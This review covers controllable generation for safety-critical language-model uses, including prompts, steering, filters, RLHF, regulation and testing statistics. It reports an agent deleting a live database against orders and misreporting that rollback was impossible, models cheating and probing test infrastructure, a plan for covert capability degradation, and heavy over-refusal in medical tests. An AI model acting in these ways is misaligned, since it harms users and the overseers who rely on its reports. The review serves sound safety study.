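# Controllable text generation for safety-critical uses of large language models

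## What controlled generation is and where it can act

Controlled text generation means making a language model's output meet stated requirements, such as a topic, a tone or the absence of dangerous advice. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into meeting those requirements and keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. The second part makes the problem hard. For example, a hospital assistant could avoid ever recommending a dangerous dose by declining every question, but it would then be useless to the hospital.

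Suppose a patient with a liver condition asks such an assistant how much paracetamol she can take. Her record shows that her doctor has capped each dose at 500 mg. General advice for adults often allows 1,000 mg, so a dose that is too high for her is common in the model's training text.

### How a language model writes

The assistant's software joins the patient's question to other text, perhaps the hospital's instructions and an extract from her record, to form the prompt. The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software samples one token, adds it to the text,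 and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the sampled token marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, write one pass through the model as a composition of functions:

P(next token | s) = f_T ∘ f_{T−1} ∘ … ∘ f_1 (s)

Here s is the text so far, T is the number of layers, and the sign ∘ means that the output of one function is the input of the next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it:

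P(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Nothing in this loop checks a finished sentence against a fact. Suppose the response so far is "You can take up to", and the model gives "500" a probability of 0.7, "1000" 0.2, and everything else the remaining 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and real tokenizers may split a number into pieces.) One time in five, the patient reads double her limit, even though the right figure was in the prompt. Every token after the sampled "1000" depends on it, so the rest of the response will probably be consistent with the mistake.

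### Conditions and constraints

*Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022), a survey that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, defines a condition as a testable statement about the input and a constraint as a testable statement about the output. For example, "the record lists a dose of 500 mg" is a condition, and "the answer gives no dose above 500 mg" is a constraint. A developer can meet a condition by supplying the right input, but someone has to check the output to know whether it satisfies a constraint.

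The literature often blurs the distinction between an input to the model and a requirement on its output. Liang and colleagues write controlled generation as P(X | C), where C is a set of "control conditions". The notation puts C where an input would go, but C stands for attributes that the finished text should have. Describing these attributes in the prompt makes them more likely but doesn't check that the text has them.

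Reinforcement learning can take output constraints into account during training by scoring finished text, as Gârbacea and Mei discuss in their survey. They therefore go too far in claiming that training cannot do this and that developers can only sample from the trained model and inspect the results. Still, the score arrives only at the end of the response, and it is hard to work out which of several hundred tokens raised or lowered it.

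They also separate hard constraints, such as the 500 mg cap, which a text either meets or breaks, from soft ones, such as "Answer in a reassuring tone", which it meets to a degree.

### Five places to intervene

A developer can control generation by changing the input to the composition f_T ∘ … ∘ f_1, the functions themselves, the vectors passed between them, or the output.

| Point of intervention | What changes | What the developer needs |
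|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text s | Ordinary use of the model |
| Weights | The functions f_1, …, f_T | The weights, training data and computing power |
| Hidden states | The vectors between layers | Read and write access while the model runs |
| Next-token probabilities | The output of f_T, before sampling | The probabilities at every step |
| Finished text | Nothing in the model; a filter passes, blocks or replaces the response | The response |

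Which control methods a developer can use depends on their access to the model. Si, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that methods acting on hidden states or next-token probabilities require access to the model's internals. A hospital that rents a closed model from its provider is mostly limited to writing prompts and filtering responses.

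The prompt is the easiest place to start. The hospital can state the 500 mg cap there and instruct the model to give no other figure. But the prompt can also introduce errors. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examined how models handle false medical evidence in the prompt and found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 outputs. The false evidence often misled the models. If a clerk has typed 5000 instead of 500, an instruction to follow the record makes matters worse.

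Changing the weights means further training, for instance on conversations in which the right response defers to the patient's record. Training alters the model for every later user, so it suits general habits but not one patient's cap, which the doctor may revise next week. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: training sets stable defaults, and run-time controls handle what developers could not foresee during training, such as a changed policy or a local law. A system can combine the two. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk.

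To act on hidden states, a developer first has to find out what they encode. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads an attribute of the text from a hidden state. Cheng and Amo Alonso use the form

f_t(x_t) = ν(W_tᵀ x_t)

where x_t is the hidden state after layer t. (In this formula f_t is the probe, not the layer.) W_t holds learned weights, so W_tᵀ x_t is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and ν converts the sum into a score, such as a probability that the text is toxic. To fit the probe, they ran labelled texts through the model, recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer, and adjusted W_t until the scores matched the labels. On held-out texts the probes reached about 90% accuracy for toxicity and about 80% for sentiment. Latent steering then adds a vector θ_t to the state, so that the next layer receives x_t + θ_t. For the patient's question, this could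 plausibly make the response more cautious. It is much less plausible that the model has a direction for "500 and not 1000, for this patient", and a developer who needs an exact number should probably look elsewhere.

One such place is the step just before sampling. The software can set the probability of "1000" to zero and rescale the others, so the model cannot produce that token there. But a rule enforces only what it states, so this one would still allow "Take two of the large tablets," which contains no forbidden number. The developer can instead use a scorer that estimates where each candidate token is likely to lead. This covers more cases but adds computing time at every token.

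Finally, a separate program can compare each dose in the finished response with the record and withhold the response if they don't match. A similar check can run on the patient's question before the model starts, as *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes. Such additions can change a deployed system's behaviour substantially without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for vetted partners. The difference is a set of safeguards, including classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model takes over the request and the user sees a notice. The Messages API blocks the request by default.

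*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 refused answers on one set of specialist medical questions. Of these, 266 came back empty, and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system had produced and then blocked.

### Steering and control

People often use "steering" and "control" interchangeably, but Cheng and Amo Alonso usefully distinguish them. Steering biases a model's hidden states or outputs towards a desired result without guaranteeing it. Control enforces a stated set of acceptable values, with a proof that the result lies in the set. An instruction in the prompt is a form of steering, while deleting "1000" from the list of possible next tokens is a form of control, though only over that token at that step.

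So it always makes sense to ask what a guarantee covers. LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso's own method, guarantees that a hidden state ends up where a probe scores it as acceptable. The text may still be unacceptable, because the probe may score the state wrongly or the later layers may not carry the change through to the words. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that a guarantee about the text needs rigid further assumptions.

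A prior question is whether the desired output can be reached at all. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a system that a user tries to control through prompts. The reachable set is the set of measured outputs that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given starting text. The model is controllable on a set of outputs if every starting text can reach all of them. In one test, three small models had to write stories at a requested level of formality, with feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, within the test's tolerance, from at least 90% of starting texts, but SmolLM3-3B was not. If prompting cannot reliably set a story's formality, it may not reliably set subtler properties either.

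*GenCtrl* also supplies a bound on how many samples a tester needs:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

N is the number of distinct outcomes, δ is the tolerated chance of error, and p is the probability below which the tester agrees to ignore an outcome. With two outcomes (safe and unsafe), δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the bound gives 368 samples. After that many, the tester can be 95% confident of having seen every outcome that occurs at least 1% of the time. But a hospital may care about a fatal answer that occurs once in ten thousand conversations, for which the same formula gives 36,887 samples. The guarantee also holds only for the kind of prompts the tester sampled, so it does not cover someone who is trying to break the assistant with different ones.

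### What researchers measure

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that produce a harmful response. Studies count successes differently. Si and colleagues count any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so a rambling, useless reply counts the same as a dangerous one. Their figure is easy to reproduce but may overstate the harm.

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, refusing harmless requests. Testers measure it with harmless questions that look alarming. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, builds such questions from phrases like "kill the pain" and from legitimate requests for the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. Most models seem to refuse few ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) checked four models in nine languages and found that none explicitly refused in more than 0.44% of its responses. In *HealthBench-Psych*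 (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused in 10 of 610 mental-health conversations (1.6%). These refusals clustered on psychiatric medication, a topic close to the patient's question about her dose, and on clinicians' requests about patient care.

A low average refusal rate can hide high rates on particular kinds of questions. Claude Fable 5 refused only 3 of the same 610 conversations, but Okonkwo and colleagues found that it refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refusals were on basic-science questions. A biology classifier that flags too many harmless questions would produce that pattern, and Anthropic concedes that it prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. It later reported fewer false positives for the successor, Fable 5.1.

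Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises when an intervention garbles the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso score their texts with a model from a different family, Qwen-2.5-3B, because language models tend to score their own output more favourably. Perplexity does not measure truth, so a fluent sentence such as "You can take up to 1000 mg" can score well even if the dose is wrong.

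To check whether control has reduced a model's ability, researchers give the same benchmark exam to the unmodified and controlled models and compare their accuracy. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. When Okonkwo and colleagues counted refusals as errors, Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA, which reflects how often a user gets a correct answer. It scored 96.6% on the questions it answered, which reflects what the model knows. The questions it refused were apparently not the hard ones, since three other models all correctly answered 83.3% of the questions it missed.

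A control method can also score well on the behavior it targets and still make the model worse at the task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose correctly between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method slightly beat plain prompting on the initial decision (42.00% to 40.50%), so a test that stopped there would have favored it. But it succeeded less often in the follow-up (16.25% to 24.50%).

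### From sentiment to safety

Early work on controlled generation dealt mostly with sentiment, style and personalised dialogue, in models far smaller than today's. Several of the basic mechanisms date from then. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists Plug and Play Language Models, which use gradients from an attribute model to steer generation, and GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE, which alter next-token probabilities. Activation steering took its current form in 2023, when researchers began to build vectors from the difference between hidden states on opposing prompts. By 2025, its uses included producing safe responses without blanket refusal, according to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026). Safety had become the main aim by then. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers, all later than ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 22 of them set out to reduce unsafe outputs or resist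 attacks.

In June 2026, the original system card for Fable 5, a major commercial assistant, listed steering vectors, prompt modification and a light form of fine-tuning as possible ways to make the model less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users would not see this happening. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as well as critics' complaint that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic backed down within days, and the revised card describes a visible fallback to an older model.

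## What safety-critical deployments require of generated text

A use of generated text is safety-critical when an error can injure someone or cause a large, irreversible loss before anyone catches it. A hospital assistant that tells patients what dose to take is one example, because a wrong dose can injure a patient, who may take it before anyone else reads the answer.

Both conditions matter. If the assistant sends the same sentence to a pharmacist, who checks it against the record before the patient hears it, the danger is smaller, although the model is no more accurate. But a human reader does not always catch errors. Ji and colleagues describe "overreliance", in which users treat a model's output as established fact. A pharmacist who has approved four hundred correct doses in a row may check the next one less carefully.

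### Failures on record

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT, and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The physicians who treated him never saw his conversation, so what he read is uncertain. When they put a similar question to an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. A fact-checker might have passed that answer because bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, and the answer was dangerous only to someone who planned to eat the bromide.

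Unlike a case report, Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, provides error rates. Based on the accuracy figures in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system missed the expected diagnosis in 17% of complex simulated cases and 20% of more typical emergency ones, while physicians missed far more.

In mental-health chat, the danger can build up over many messages. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That month the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In October it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.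 On more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose difficult cases and graded them automatically, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate for ordinary users.

When a language model controls a robot, its text becomes physical movement. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025) asked several models to judge whether a robot should carry out various commands. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, such as taking away a person's mobility aid. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the harm can be hard to recognize from the command alone, because it contains no alarming word and the same movement is helpful when a user has just sat down and wants her crutches put against the wall.

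Code that acts on live equipment has the same problem. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent's output then wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data, but an agent writing control code for a chemical plant's valves could cause damage that restoring a backup would not repair. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that keeping the agent out of live databases no longer depended on it following instructions.

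### Constraints, sorted by how to check them

These failures call for different constraints, and what a developer can promise about each one depends largely on how the software can check it.

| Constraint | Example | Who or what checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact form | The reply has a drug name, a number and a unit | A parser, with certainty | The number is wrong |
| Forbidden content | No encouragement of self-harm | A word list for fixed phrases, a scorer for meaning | The scorer misjudges a paraphrase or a context |
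| Faithfulness to a source | Every dose matches the patient's record | A field-by-field comparison, or a reader if the source is prose | The source is wrong |
| Scope and abstention | Questions about chest pain go to a nurse | Test cases that experts have labelled | A case falls outside the labels |
| Limits on actions | The robot arm stays below a set speed near people | Software or hardware outside the model | A permitted action does harm |

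*Exact form* is the easiest requirement to check. A schema is a formal description of the fields a record must have and the type of value each may hold. A parser can check in microseconds whether an output fits the schema, and decoding software can block any output that doesn't. A list of permitted robot commands works similarly. But fitting the schema doesn't make the values correct, so a record could give the liver patient's limit as either 500 mg or 1,000 mg and still fit.

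Only some bans on *forbidden content* can be written as exact rules. Software can check for a banned string, but deciding whether text encourages self-harm requires a judgment about meaning, which the software has to leave to a scorer that makes mistakes.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark around this gradient from meaning to wording. One of its targets starts with a broad intent, that the text should express autonomy. At the next level, the text should do this by presenting decisions as the speaker's own. At the finest level, it must include the word "self-authored", which a word search can check. Exact wordings are the easiest constraints to check, but how easy they are to meet depends on the method. With the model Gemma-2-9B, one common form of latent steering scored 2.76 out of 4 on the broad intents and 0.07 on the exact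 wordings, where the score combines meeting the target with fluency and following the instruction. Plain prompting scored about 3 at every level.

*Faithfulness* means that the output adds nothing to its source and changes nothing in it. Drug-safety reporting depends on it. A company that translates or summarises a report of a suspected side effect must not introduce a drug that the patient never took, and developers have built guardrails against this error. Output based on a database can be checked by comparing fields, but checking output based on a doctor's free-text letter requires a second reading of the letter, which can go wrong in the same places as the first.

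*Scope and abstention* cover when the system should decline, ask for more information or hand over to a person. The right choice depends on context, so it cannot be judged from the generated text alone. "Take 500 mg and rest" may be fine for a headache but dangerous for a patient who said two messages earlier that she had taken thirty tablets. Testers therefore need labelled cases, and clinicians will disagree about some of the labels.

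*Limits on actions* apply to what the surrounding system does with the text. If the model's account has no permission to delete a database, writing "delete the database" has no effect. Such limits are often the firmest protection available because they hold whatever the model writes. They have to cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final result. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of medical agents should assess process safety and resource use along with the final output. A test that scored only the diagnosis would give full marks to an agent that reached the right one after ordering a risky and pointless biopsy.

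### What the running system needs

A constraint is useless if the check finishes too late. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres during a half-second check. A chat assistant has more time, but it is still limited. If it generates a 300-token response at 50 tokens a second, and a filter has to read the whole response before releasing any of it, a patient using it waits six seconds to start reading instead of starting almost at once. Checking each token as it is generated avoids this wait, but the checker then has to judge unfinished sentences.

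Operators also need records so that, after an injury, an investigator can determine which model version ran, what the prompt contained, which rules applied and whether any check fired. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists such records among the advantages of run-time controls. Some guardrails provide a policy identifier, a risk score and a decision trace for every query, whereas a change to a model's weights leaves no comparable trace in an individual response.

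Finally, rules change faster than models. When a regulator withdraws a drug, the assistant should stop recommending it that day. An operator who can edit a rule or a list can make that change within the hour, without retraining the model.

### Where requirements conflict

Some of these requirements pull against each other, and a developer has to decide in advance which gives way.

A faithful summary of a side-effect report about a patient's overdose must keep the drug, the amount and the patient's intention. A filter against self-harm content may block those details, and omitting them could hide a pattern that the regulator needs to see. The filter has to distinguish reports from requests, which a filter built for public chat probably doesn't do.

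Requiring an exact output format can conflict with allowing the model to abstain. If the schema requires a number for the maximum dose and the record contains none, the model has to invent one, which the software was meant to prevent. The schema's designers can easily avoid this by including a permitted value for "not in the record".

Stopping is a safe default for only some machines. A robot arm over a conveyor belt can usually freeze without hurting anyone, but a car in the fast lane can't, and neither can a care robot that is halfway through lifting someone out of bed. A mental-health service has a similar problem at night if its rules require a handover to a counsellor and none is on duty. Replying "I can't help with that" would comply with the rule on content, but it may be the worst reply available.

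Requiring precise wording can also make the rest of the answer worse. Xu and colleagues note that their finest-grained constraints may interfere with following the user's instruction. Requiring a warning in every answer has the same weakness, since patients will soon skip it.

### What regulators ask for

Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can review the basis of each recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. An assistant that gives a dose directly to a patient does not qualify, because it is not supporting a health professional. Separate final guidance from the FDA (2026) covers apps that drug companies supply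 with their prescription medicines.

The FDA is still seeking input on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has legal authority for the approaches discussed. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments by November.

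The paper grades risk by how independently a function acts and by the consequence of relying on it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence: non-directive information, information that directs an action, supervised action and fully autonomous action. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains the grading by consequence. An assistant that tells the liver patient how much to take gives information that directs an action, and one that changed her prescription by itself would be more independent. Both would rate high on consequence.

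Under the framework in the FDA's paper, the agency would evaluate the final device as configured, not the foundation model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Its review would then cover filters, decoding rules and prompts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists device master files for foundation models among the FDA paper's topics. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information that a device maker can refer to without seeing it. This might help a hospital whose provider won't disclose how it trained the model.

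The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, though these requirements do not apply yet. Article 15 requires such systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so much depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Other articles require automatic logs and human oversight.

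According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and safety components of critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products under Annex I. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. A numerical accuracy requirement might eventually appear in these standards, since a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment changed little and mostly gave Brussels more time. That seems right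 on accuracy, because a developer reading Article 15 still can't tell whether one dangerous answer in a thousand is acceptable.

### The targets of functional safety

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems have numerical limits on failure rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which sets a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

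| Level | Function rarely called on: failures per demand | Function in frequent or continuous use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A valve that must close when pressure gets too high, perhaps once every several years, belongs in the middle column. At SIL 2, it may fail on at most one in a hundred such occasions.

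The measured rates for language models look poor against these figures. The updated GPT-5 fell short in 9% of OpenAI's difficult conversations about self-harm, which would barely meet SIL 1 for a rarely used function, and MAI-DxO's 17% would not meet it. Neither figure is a rate of *dangerous* failure, since a missed diagnosis may do no harm if the doctor orders another test, and both come from hard cases.

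The right-hand column fits an assistant in constant use better, and its limits are much stricter. Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 100 dose questions an hour. To stay below SIL 1's upper limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, it must give a dangerous answer to fewer than one in ten million questions (10⁻⁵ / 100 = 10⁻⁷).

The numbers in IEC 61508 may also not apply to a language model, because they cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Software faults are systematic, meaning that the same input in the same state causes the same fault every time, and the standard addresses them by prescribing how to specify, write and test the program. A language model fits neither category well, because it doesn't wear out and nobody wrote a specification against which an inspector could check its weights.

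One way around this is to leave the model unrated and put the safety function outside it. If the model gives a dangerous dose once in 100 answers, and a separate dose checker misses one such error in 1,000, then a dangerous answer gets through once in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, but a typing error in the record they both use would make both fail at once.

### How many tests a claim needs

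Suppose a tester puts n questions to the assistant and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which a clean result would have had a probability below 5%. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

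p ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 by the exact formula), and the one-in-ten-million target above would take 30 million. The earlier bound from *GenCtrl* required 36,887 trials for the 1 in 10,000 rate because it divides the 5% chance of error between two outcomes, safe and unsafe.

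None of the trials can fail. After a single failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. The reviewer must also be able to recognise a dangerous answer. If a pharmacist spends two minutes on each response, 30,000 trials take 1,000 hours. If an automatic grader replaces the pharmacist and misses half the dangerous answers, a test in which it finds no failures supports a bound of only 6/n.

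Test prompts can easily lose their independence. A tester who writes 300 questions and uses software to reword each one a hundred times has 30,000 prompts, but if rewordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials.

Changes in the inputs are a bigger problem. The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate over the mix of questions in the test. Suppose one question in a thousand came from a patient with a liver condition. Then the 30,000 clean trials include only 30 such patients, and for them the data can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The published "less than 1 in 10,000" is therefore almost useless to a liver clinic that adopts the assistant because of it, even though the software hasn't changed and the testers made no mistake.

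An adversary is the extreme case of changed inputs. Random testing estimates how common failures are, but an attacker needs only one. If one prompt in a billion gets a dangerous answer, the average failure rate is negligible, but anyone who finds that prompt can get the answer every time. Ji and colleagues observed in 2023 that a control's success often depends on how determined the user is to get around it. Testing with ordinary patients' questions does not measure this, however many are used.

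Trial results also stop being reliable evidence about a system once it changes, because the trials tested the old version. This conflicts with the demand for rules that operators can edit within the hour. The hospital can change the assistant and still rely on evidence that took 1,000 hours to collect only if the change is confined to a part it can verify separately, such as an entry in a list of withdrawn drugs. An edited prompt can affect any answer, so the hospital would have to test again or trust that little has changed.

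### The price of too much caution

A system that refuses everything passes all these tests, but its refusals also harm people, who are harder to count. Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gives a way to estimate how many.

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, imitates the way a doctor works up a case. The system under test sees a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, and can then ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" model answers from the full case file, and invents a realistic result if the file doesn't contain the test. A judge model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On the emergency cases the figures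 were 80% and 47%.

Suppose, then, that a system as good as MAI-DxO refuses a share r of the complex cases and a physician with textbooks and online references takes those over. Out of 100 patients, the number with a correct diagnosis is

83(1 − r) + 36r = 83 − 47r

Every ten refusals cost about five correct diagnoses. At the 17.4% refusal rate that Okonkwo and colleagues measured for Claude Fable 5 on MedQA, the total falls from 83 to about 75. At its 99.4% on rare diseases it falls to 36, and the hospital might as well not have bought the system. (Fable 5 is a different system on different questions, and the sum assumes that refusals fall evenly on easy and hard cases.)

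A machine's mistakes may be worse than a doctor's, perhaps because they come with more confidence or because nobody follows them up. The system errs in 17% of complex cases and the physicians in 64%, so refusing would reduce the total harm only if an average machine error did nearly four times as much damage as an average human one (64 / 17 ≈ 3.8). In emergency cases, it would have to do about 2.7 times as much.

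These calculations probably overstate the benefit. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they could consult in a hospital, and EconoTimes stresses that simulated cases do not directly measure effects on patients' health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date. Even if the true advantage is half as large, refusing every case for safety's sake would still forgo a large benefit. A refusal helps only when the system is likely to do worse than whoever takes over, so the developer needs a way to identify those cases.

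## Control by instructions and by training

A hospital can tell its assistant which questions to hand over to a nurse by putting an instruction in the system prompt, which is text that the software places before everything the user types. The instruction works on a rented model, adds a few tokens to each request, and takes a minute to revise.

But a system prompt cannot guarantee compliance, because it only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that an instruction to follow the patient's record lowers the probability of "1000" from 0.2 to 0.01. The software can still sample that token, and would do so about 100 times in 10,000 such questions. For this reason, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) call prompt-only control a soft preference in *ProSocialAlign*, and argue that rewording a request can be enough to defeat it.

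In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how much instructions reduce cheating, such as looking up a published solution. He ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no instruction against it and 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the instruction increased cheating. The type of cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

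### Approved answers and preferences

Training puts the desired behaviour into the weights, so that it no longer depends on a reminder in the prompt. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts x with approved responses y, and the training software adjusts the weights θ to make those responses more probable:

maximise Σ log π_θ(y | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. After training on enough examples in which the right answer defers to the patient's record, the model will usually defer in new cases as well. The method needs good specialised data, which some fields lack, as Ji and colleagues point out. The data also contain only good answers, so training never directly penalises a fluent response with the wrong dose.

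Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between better and worse answers. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score r(x, y) that predicts their choices:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, so a lead of two points means that people should prefer that response about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

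maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and responses, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the trained model's own responses, so it grows as the model drifts from π_ref. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only roughly measures what people like. Maximising the reward alone tends to make the text worse, since a model that drifts far enough will produce text that scores well but that nobody would want.

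The objective has an exact solution, which training approximates:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The formula shows how far RLHF can reduce the liver patient's risk of a wrong dose. Suppose the starting model gives her the correct 500 mg answer 80% of the time and the wrong 1,000 mg answer 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the correct answer five points higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the wrong dose about once in 600 answers. With β = 0.5, it does so about once in 88,000. The probability never reaches zero, because the exponential multiplies the starting probability by a positive number. A developer can keep lowering β, but the result then depends more on the reward model being right.

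Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to do without the reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to that prompt. What remains is

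P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

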